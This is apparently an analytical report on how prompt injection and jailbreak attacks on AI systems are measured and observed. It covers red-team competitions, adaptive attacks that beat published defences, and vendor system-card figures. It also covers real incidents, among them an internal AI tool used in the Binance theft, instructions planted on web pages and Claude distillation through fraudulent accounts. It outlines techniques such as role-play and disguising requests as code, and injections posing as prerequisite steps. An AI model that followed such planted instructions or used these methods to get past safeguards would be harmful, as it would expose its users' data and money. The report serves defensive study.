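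The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. A single attack was enough to break 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them on most models. Every attack in the set had already worked on some model, so these figures don't show that a newcomer would succeed within ten tries. Attacks did carry over from one model to another. Those that beat the most robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to fail in the same ways. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not proportionally more resistant to attack.

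Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two government institutes, analysed a later Gray Swan competition that used a stricter definition of success. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Concealment matters because a user who sees a strange payment in the assistant's reply can cancel it. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% in the earlier competition doesn't show that agents improved, because the organisers set a harder goal and counted attempts instead of sessions.

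In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new safety classifiers. Competitors had to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one at each of eight levels. The larger prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, and with a universal jailbreak they don't have to find a new method for each.

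HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats in a week. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Successful methods included putting requests into code, role-playing, and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

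The result is better read as a measure of effort than as a success rate, because many chats were presumably practice or small variations on an earlier failure, and HackerOne doesn't say how many people passed some levels but not all. A few hundred motivated people needed up to a week to find one clearly universal method against this version of the defence. A state weapons programme could search for longer, although it would also have other sources of expertise.

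### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, and it may do well simply because its designers knew what was on the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

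The automated attacks all work in a loop in which a program proposes attacks, runs them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best attacks to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used three versions. One used the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text would help, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and the third repeatedly selected and mutated attacks. They found the parameter-based method unreliable and generally recommend the others. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. When compared with the fixed attacks, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

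Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defences, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the selection-and-mutation method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this, because the model is already trying to fulfil that request.

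Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because the test procedure differed for each. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and tested each defence on its own, while vendors usually combine several. A defence that makes attacks harder may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. The study is strong evidence against reporting near-zero success rates from fixed attacks as proof of security.

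Some of the automated methods may already be becoming less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites work newer than *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) in which optimisation methods did less well against larger and more recent models. The models may be more secure, or attackers may only need other methods.

### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

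If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. At 1% per try, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of success, and at 0.1%, 693. Software can easily make that many tries, so a low success rate gives a company little protection if one success exposes its files.

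Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Suppose someone sends an injection that works 0.1% of the time to 100,000 mailboxes, and each owner's assistant reads it. On average, the attacker hijacks 100 assistants. If the assistants all run the same model and tend to fail together, the average is still 100, but one email might hijack none of them and the next might hijack thousands.

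Measured success rates for repeated attacks often differ from what the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan test of that older model. The success rate for very strong attacks was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

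The likely reason is that some targets are harder to break than others. If 37% of targets could never be broken and each of the rest broke on 7.5% of tries, the average success rate for a single try would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The rate would be about 34% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers just as well, and the resistant targets might break after a thousand tries. But any variation of this kind makes the formula overestimate the attacker's success over repeated tries. As the easier targets are broken, the hard ones make up more of those that remain, so later tries succeed less often than the first.

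An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The 1% and 95% rates for the same defences in Nasr and colleagues' study show how large this effect can be. With *p* at 1%, the formula predicts a 10% chance of success after ten tries, but it does not account for an attacker who changes *p*.

Where an attacker makes attempts also matters. A person attempting a jailbreak sees each answer and can adjust the next prompt, but the vendor can see the failures too and may close the account. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email may never find out whether it worked, but can buy the same assistant, practise on a private account, and send the victim only the best version. The victim's logs would then show one attempt, even after hundreds of practice runs.

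The environment can change an attack's success rate more than the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reported two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

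### When a larger set of attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers train agents to resist future attacks by running an automated attacker against the agent in a test environment, keeping the attacks that work, and retraining the agent on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a larger collection of attacks often didn't make the agent safer.

One experiment ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks each against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The programs were much closer on Llama-8B, with totals of 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

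The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it would have taken without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the tasks itself and received a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Afterwards, the researchers tested each agent on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The table gives the worst of the three results, along with the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent still completed without an attack. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of those ordinary tasks and Llama-8B 40.2%.

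| Agent and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer collection | Hijacked, PISmith collection | Ordinary tasks completed, RL-Hammer | Ordinary tasks completed, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% | 16.5% |
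| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% | 53.6% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first gap, of eight tasks, is large. The others are one or two tasks. The gap of eight is about 1.9 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agent that attackers hijacked more often also completed more ordinary tasks, so part of the gap may be because it was more willing to act.

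Training on either collection of attacks still helped Qwen3-4B on the 40 tasks compared with no training, because the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, the larger collection helped less than the smaller one.

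He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. An attack program earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, the reward does little to push it toward others. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording. RL-Hammer's designers had already noticed that their program could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

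To check for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a set of basic techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained injections from a separate source. If a collection kept gaining new techniques, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stayed flat or fell after an early stage. This supports the explanation, although it relies on a language model's judgement and a single outside set of attacks. A more direct test would train one agent on a whole collection and another on a small, varied selection from it, because comparing two programs can't separate the effect of a collection's size from the programs' other differences.

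Other researchers have noticed the same lack of variety. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* lists it as a weakness of small attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. *AutoPI* (2026) sorted injection techniques into six classes and found that three existing attackers covered four, two and one of them. Its own attacker covered five, though some other attackers succeeded in more scenarios. A vendor that reports thousands of blocked attacks may therefore have tested very few techniques.

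The proposed remedy, also called PIPETTE, gives the attacking program an extra reward when a working injection uses a technique missing from the collection. It also trains the agent to reason about whether an action serves the user's task. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks across the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

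The second figure matters as much as the first, because an agent that stops whenever it sees suspicious text is very hard to hijack but not very useful. In the supervised tests above, Llama-8B resisted more attacks than it did after reinforcement learning, but it completed only about one in six ordinary tasks.

### What recent system cards report

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports prompt injection results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. On jailbreaks, OpenAI has published how often GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, refuses to give forbidden help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests.

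| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection against browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 | Direct injection through chat | About 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 | Injection through tools and outside content | 2.94% to 3.77% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 8.5% not refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 41%) |

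These are large improvements. On Gray Swan's earlier test, ten attempts broke Opus 4.5 about a third of the time. The two tests may differ, but the differences alone seem unlikely to explain a fall to 2.0%. OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks, citing its own tests and work by outside testers.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. They are not a random sample, since Anthropic built the browser test itself. If the 15 attempts behind the 2.0% figure were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, at least one of a hundred tries would succeed about 13% of the time, although the experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that the true figure would be somewhat lower.

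The jailbreak figure measures only how often Astra itself refuses, on average. OpenAI surrounds the model with classifiers and looks for abuse after the fact, so a request that Astra doesn't refuse may still fail. But an attacker needs only one useful answer and can try again after a refusal. The average also doesn't show how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the public version, has stricter limits in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and passes some requests to a different model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in the card's attack tests ran on that fallback model. A user attacking "Fable 5.1" may therefore be attacking the fallback model, and the product is only as secure as the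 weaker of the two. The safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks that paddo says had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Comparisons between companies are much less reliable than comparisons between one company's successive models. VentureBeat compared four vendors' safety documents in June 2026 and found that they measured different things. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK institute, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Meta had no equivalent card for a closed model.

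Testing every model with the same attacker doesn't make their results fully comparable. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work on coding and personal tasks. It replayed each one on the model under test, up to the point where an outsider could have planted text, and Shade then supplied an injection. The report warns that a model can behave oddly when it continues a task another model began. Shade also learned its attacks against Claude models, so they may work better on Claude than on other models, and a rival could get a lower rate without being safer.

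Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November. Because releases are this frequent, a published rate may describe a model that many customers no longer use.

### From a success rate to a risk

A test covers only the attacks its designers thought to include. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares existing injection benchmarks and concludes that a good result on one doesn't establish protection against the wider range of attacks. One competition collected 208,095 different injections, but all targeted an email assistant. Another test, a benchmark, splits an attack across several documents so that it takes effect only when the agent reads them together. A detector that checks each document separately could score perfectly on the competition's injections and still fail the benchmark.

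*Bad Memory* (2026) observes that earlier research mostly judges an injection by whether it succeeds within one task. Such tests can miss poisoned memory, because the planted note may cause harm in a later conversation that testers don't watch.

None of these rates measures how often criminals try. TechRepublic relays a caution that the GPT-5.6 results are not the probability of a breach in a working product. The expected number of successful attacks is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts. Ten thousand attempts at 0.1% produce ten successes on average, and ten attempts at 10% produce one, so the feature with the lower rate can have more victims. The number of attempts can also depend on the success rate. Competitors attack to win a prize, while a thief compares the likely proceeds with the cost of ordinary phishing and may give up on a feature once its success rate drops.

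The harm from each successful attack varies even more. In Zou and colleagues' competition, a leaked medical record and a scam message each counted as one policy violation, and nobody was harmed because the tools and patients were simulated. A successful attack on a deployed assistant might expose a lunch appointment or a company's payroll. The harm depends on what the assistant can access, whether anyone notices the attack, and whether the victim can reverse the damage. An assistant with a 5% failure rate and access to one calendar may do less harm than one with a 0.5% failure rate that can approve payments.

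## What has been observed in live use

Evidence of what criminals do with AI features, and what they gain, comes from companies investigating thefts, researchers scanning the web, and vendors who catch people misusing their products.

### An AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies this. Binance published an account on 3 November that listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the thieves' methods.

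*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed summary. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (Engineer A) clicked a malicious search advert and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing Mac software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, someone posing as a project director offered Engineer B a job. The second interview ended with a coding assignment that infected Engineer B's work computer.

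On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineer A and another wallet engineer, C. A's computer held a token that allowed software deployment. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to run a malicious script, and moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. Other transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), and about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets were eventually frozen.

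Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) emphasises that the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. That gives the June incident too much weight, since the malware came from an advert and the attackers kept only some knowledge of the team. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI "is just making hacking so much easier" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Binance's account doesn't describe the attackers using an AI model of their own, though Zhao may be right in general.

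The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the attack was the victim's own AI tool. He describes the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the over-broad permission as old methods. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, but his list matches what Binance published.

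The attackers used the tool to get from B's computer to the two machines they needed. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they used it to take control of the wallets, but this leaves out the stolen credentials they used for that step. The tool was important to the route they took, but nobody can say that the theft would have failed without it, because attackers with months to spare and a foothold inside the company might have found another route.

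An outsider supplied the input, working through an employee's computer, and the harm fell on Binance, which is repaying its customers. The public account doesn't show which protection the input broke, the last of the three questions from the first section. The attackers may have tricked the tool into exceeding its limits. Or anyone in B's position may have been able to use it to reach colleagues' machines, in which case the tool had what OWASP calls excessive agency and did only what its permissions allowed. Binance was attacked either way, but the attackers defeated a protection in the AI tool itself only if the first explanation is right. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the second explanation a little better, though most companies would do the same after any break-in.

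### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers have looked for indirect prompt injection by searching for the planted text instead of waiting for victims. In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Searching for suspicious phrases mostly found articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify each passage as part of the page's own text or out of place, and people checked the results.

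Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in summaries of their pages, and some businesses asked assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

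*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because the count treats an abandoned blog the same as a page that thousands of assistants read every day.

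Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a more alarming account in March 2026, writing that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique. In one of its examples, a scam page selling "military glasses" contains 24 separate attempts to make an AI advert reviewer approve it. Other pages contain instructions for agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and one personal site has text for hiring software describing the site's owner as extremely qualified. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an AI advert reviewer in real use.

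Google and Unit 42 differ partly because they grade the same kind of text by different standards. Unit 42 rates severity by what an injection asks for, so a one-line comment telling an agent to delete its database is "critical". Google considers how likely the command is to work, and found most of the destructive ones no more sophisticated than the pranks. Attempts at data destruction make up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, which sounds much worse if they are judged by what they ask for than by their chance of working. The security company Forcepoint points out in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that the danger also depends on what the agent reading the page can do.

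The trend is also uncertain, because Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but gave no counts. If the count rose from 25 to 33, the difference of 8 would be about one standard error (√(25 + 33) ≈ 7.6) and could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 1,000 to 1,320 would be more than six standard errors. Google expects attempts to grow in both number and sophistication, for reasons that don't depend on the 32% figure: agents can now do more, and attackers can automate more of their work.

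In most of these cases an outsider supplied the input, and those at risk are the agent's user or an employer or advertising platform that relies on the agent. A scan examines the pages and not the assistants that read them, so it can't show whether any protection failed, and the malicious pages are counted as attempted attacks. A notice asking AI crawlers to stay away isn't an attack, although a detector may flag it as an injection.

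### Copying a model through false accounts

The best-documented case of model extraction comes from its target, Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

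| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

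MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Some requests were for training material that is expensive to produce by hand. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, so that another model could learn from the steps as well as the result. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplied scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also saw requests to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass censorship.

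Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

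None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report on the accusation. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between theft and standard industry practice. Most of the requests could have come from an ordinary customer, and sending them through permitted accounts would have been misuse that only broke the vendor's terms. But the false accounts also got around the regional block and Anthropic's bans, so the campaigns involved both an attack on the limits on who may use Claude and misuse of its answers. The direct harm was to Anthropic, because a competitor gained at its expense.

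Anthropic argues that the public is at risk too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is a prediction, and the company published no tests of the copies. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies improved. A developer could learn far more from 150,000 well-chosen examples than from 13 million repetitive ones, so outsiders would need to know how the companies used the data. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since it argues in the same post that copying explains much of the Chinese companies' progress and that the US should keep its limits on chip exports.

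### Influence campaigns with ordinary requests

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes operators who combined ChatGPT with much older methods. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

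Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them. A denial shows that a claim reached people in government, but not how many readers believed it, and it may have given the claim more publicity. Some editors clearly accepted the Iranian articles, though the number of articles does not show how many people read them. The same operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

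The more successful parts of both campaigns relied on the apparent credibility of their sources, the research centre and the invented journalists, as well as on the text. The comments had no such backing. ChatGPT may still have made the work cheaper, and perhaps improved the operators' command of the language, but nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign run without it.

The operators supplied the input themselves, so an email filter or an injection detector would have had nothing to detect. The harm fell on readers and on the people the false claims were about. An ordinary request is usually enough to produce a realistic memo or news article. Unless the operators first had to get around refusals, this was misuse and no protection failed.

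### Stolen access and forbidden images

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft says that members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They changed what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers used it to create sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

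Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. It sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in December 2024. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation.

The users supplied the prompts. The people in the images were harmed, as were the customers whose credentials the group used. Both the limit on who could use the accounts and the safeguards against such images failed, so the case is an attack as well as misuse. Replacing the stolen keys shuts out these users but doesn't remove the images from circulation or strengthen the safeguards. Strengthening the safeguards protects the people who might be pictured, but a thief could still run up a bill on someone else's account.

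### How providers detect attacks and misuse

Providers start with classifiers, and Anthropic has built some to detect attempts to copy Claude's abilities, including prompts that ask it to write out its reasoning. A single request may be hard to identify as copying. Anthropic's example of a prompt used for copying asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning, which an ordinary business user might also ask. The evidence of copying was that variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

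Providers also look at accounts, where they can compare payment methods, network addresses, request timing, and the metadata that software attaches to each request. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

A made-up example shows why the combination matters. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 99% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. That is 990 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so only 9% of the flags are correct, and banning every flagged account would mostly ban legitimate customers. Now suppose 90% of the flagged fraudulent accounts share a payment method with another flagged account, but only 1% of the flagged honest ones do. Requiring both signs leaves 891 fraudulent accounts and about 100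 honest ones, so 90% of the flags are correct.

The improvement depends on the two signs being independent among honest customers, and proxy services undermine this. An ordinary programmer who buys access through a proxy may share a payment method and network address with thousands of false accounts, and so look suspicious. Copyists can also vary their accounts. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account and routes of access, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as a single operation.

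Links between accounts can also identify who is behind them. One metadata match is weak evidence, since several people may use the same software or network, but metadata that matches named staff, a product schedule and another company's observations is much stronger evidence. Anthropic says that in some of the cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. After the Binance theft, the FBI similarly published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged other exchanges to block them.

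Tips can come from the suspects themselves. After Microsoft seized the Storm-2139 website, its lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. Microsoft had first noticed in July 2024 that customers' keys were being used to produce forbidden content, and later found that the keys had been stolen. Because the content led Microsoft to the theft, someone who used a stolen key only to write business letters might have gone unnoticed until the customer saw the charges.

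Account signals help least with indirect prompt injection, because the account is real and its owner has done nothing wrong. The provider has to notice the planted text or an action that doesn't fit the user's request. At Binance, the investigation that stopped the theft began nine days after the attackers had used the AI tool. It started with an internal alert about large transfers, which would have worked the same way if no AI had been involved.

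### What the records can establish

The Binance report shows that an internal AI tool can help thieves move through a company, if the company's account is accurate. A single case doesn't show how often this happens. Segal calls it the first large incident in which the public record addresses whether an internal AI tool helped the attackers, but earlier victims may not have checked, or may have left it out.

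Vendors rarely publish the totals needed to calculate a rate of abuse. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but it did not define "threat", and nobody can count the ones it missed. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported could be most of the fraudulent accounts on its service or a small part of them. If a vendor bans twice as many accounts this year as last, abuse may have doubled, or its detectors may have improved.

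The number of undetected campaigns can be estimated the way ecologists count animals that hide, by comparing what two independent detection methods find. Suppose one method finds 100 campaigns and the other finds 80, with 20 in common. The second method has caught 20% of the first method's campaigns. If it catches the same share of all campaigns, its 80 imply a total of about 400, of which both methods missed 240. But conspicuous campaigns are easier for every method to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Vendors could try this with their own detectors or with one another's, but they would have to publish the overlaps, which the reports described here don't give.

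Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic has the logs behind its accusations but can't easily publish them without exposing its detection methods or other customers' data. Because it named the companies publicly, they can dispute its claims. Microsoft's claims are somewhat more credible because it made them in court, where false statements can be punished and defendants can contest the evidence, but they remain allegations until a court rules.

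The absence of known victims is hard to interpret. Researchers have demonstrated flaws such as EchoLeak that no criminal is known to have exploited, and perhaps none has. But a successful injection can leave only an ordinary question and answer and one odd web request in logs that nobody may have a reason to read.

People may also keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who ran malicious code during a job interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward in that situation, and he expects late and incomplete reports without such a promise.

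## How vendors' written rules separate attacks from misuse

Anyone who reports a flaw in an AI feature has to fit the report to the vendor's written rules, which determine which team reads it, whether it gets a severity rating and whether the finder earns anything. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all give most weight to how an attack affects someone other than the person typing. Their rules differ much more on how to treat cases where a model gives the person typing something it should have refused.

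### The programmes and their rewards

Microsoft publishes a table that rates the severity of AI security flaws, and its response centre uses the table as a guide in triage. A separate list on the same page covers content issues. The centre decides whether these are in scope for investigation but doesn't rate their severity.

Google began paying for reports about its generative AI products in 2023, through a programme for abuse of product features. In October 2025 it moved them to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presents this as a single set of rules for security and abuse. The largest payments are for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives maximums of $20,000 for flagship products, such as Search and Gemini, and $15,000 for less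 central ones. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either group and $10,000 elsewhere. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The program also covers model theft, convincing phishing pages on Google's own sites, and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which probably includes poisoned memory.

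OpenAI has run a bounty for security flaws since April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the company had rewarded 409 flaws by the time it added a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The new programme covers harmful problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can move reports between the two programmes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with a suggested fix.

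Anthropic has three programmes, all on the bounty platform HackerOne. One covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Since May 2026, it has also taken reports that previously went to a separate disclosure programme. Another, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. The newest accepts jailbreaks that get dangerous help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5.

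OpenAI has also paid for jailbreaks by invitation. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions without setting off the company's moderation. A team that needed several prompts could earn $10,000.

| Programme | What it pays for | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | Ways to exploit a working product feature at scale | $13,337 |
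| Google, AI | Attacks on a victim's account or data, model theft and others | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evaded account bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology (2025) | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 |

The largest bounty is for a jailbreak, although most of the vendors' rules exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's top offer rose from $15,000 in the first version of its program to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and is now $35,000. The increase may be because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because they have become more important to the company as its models improved.

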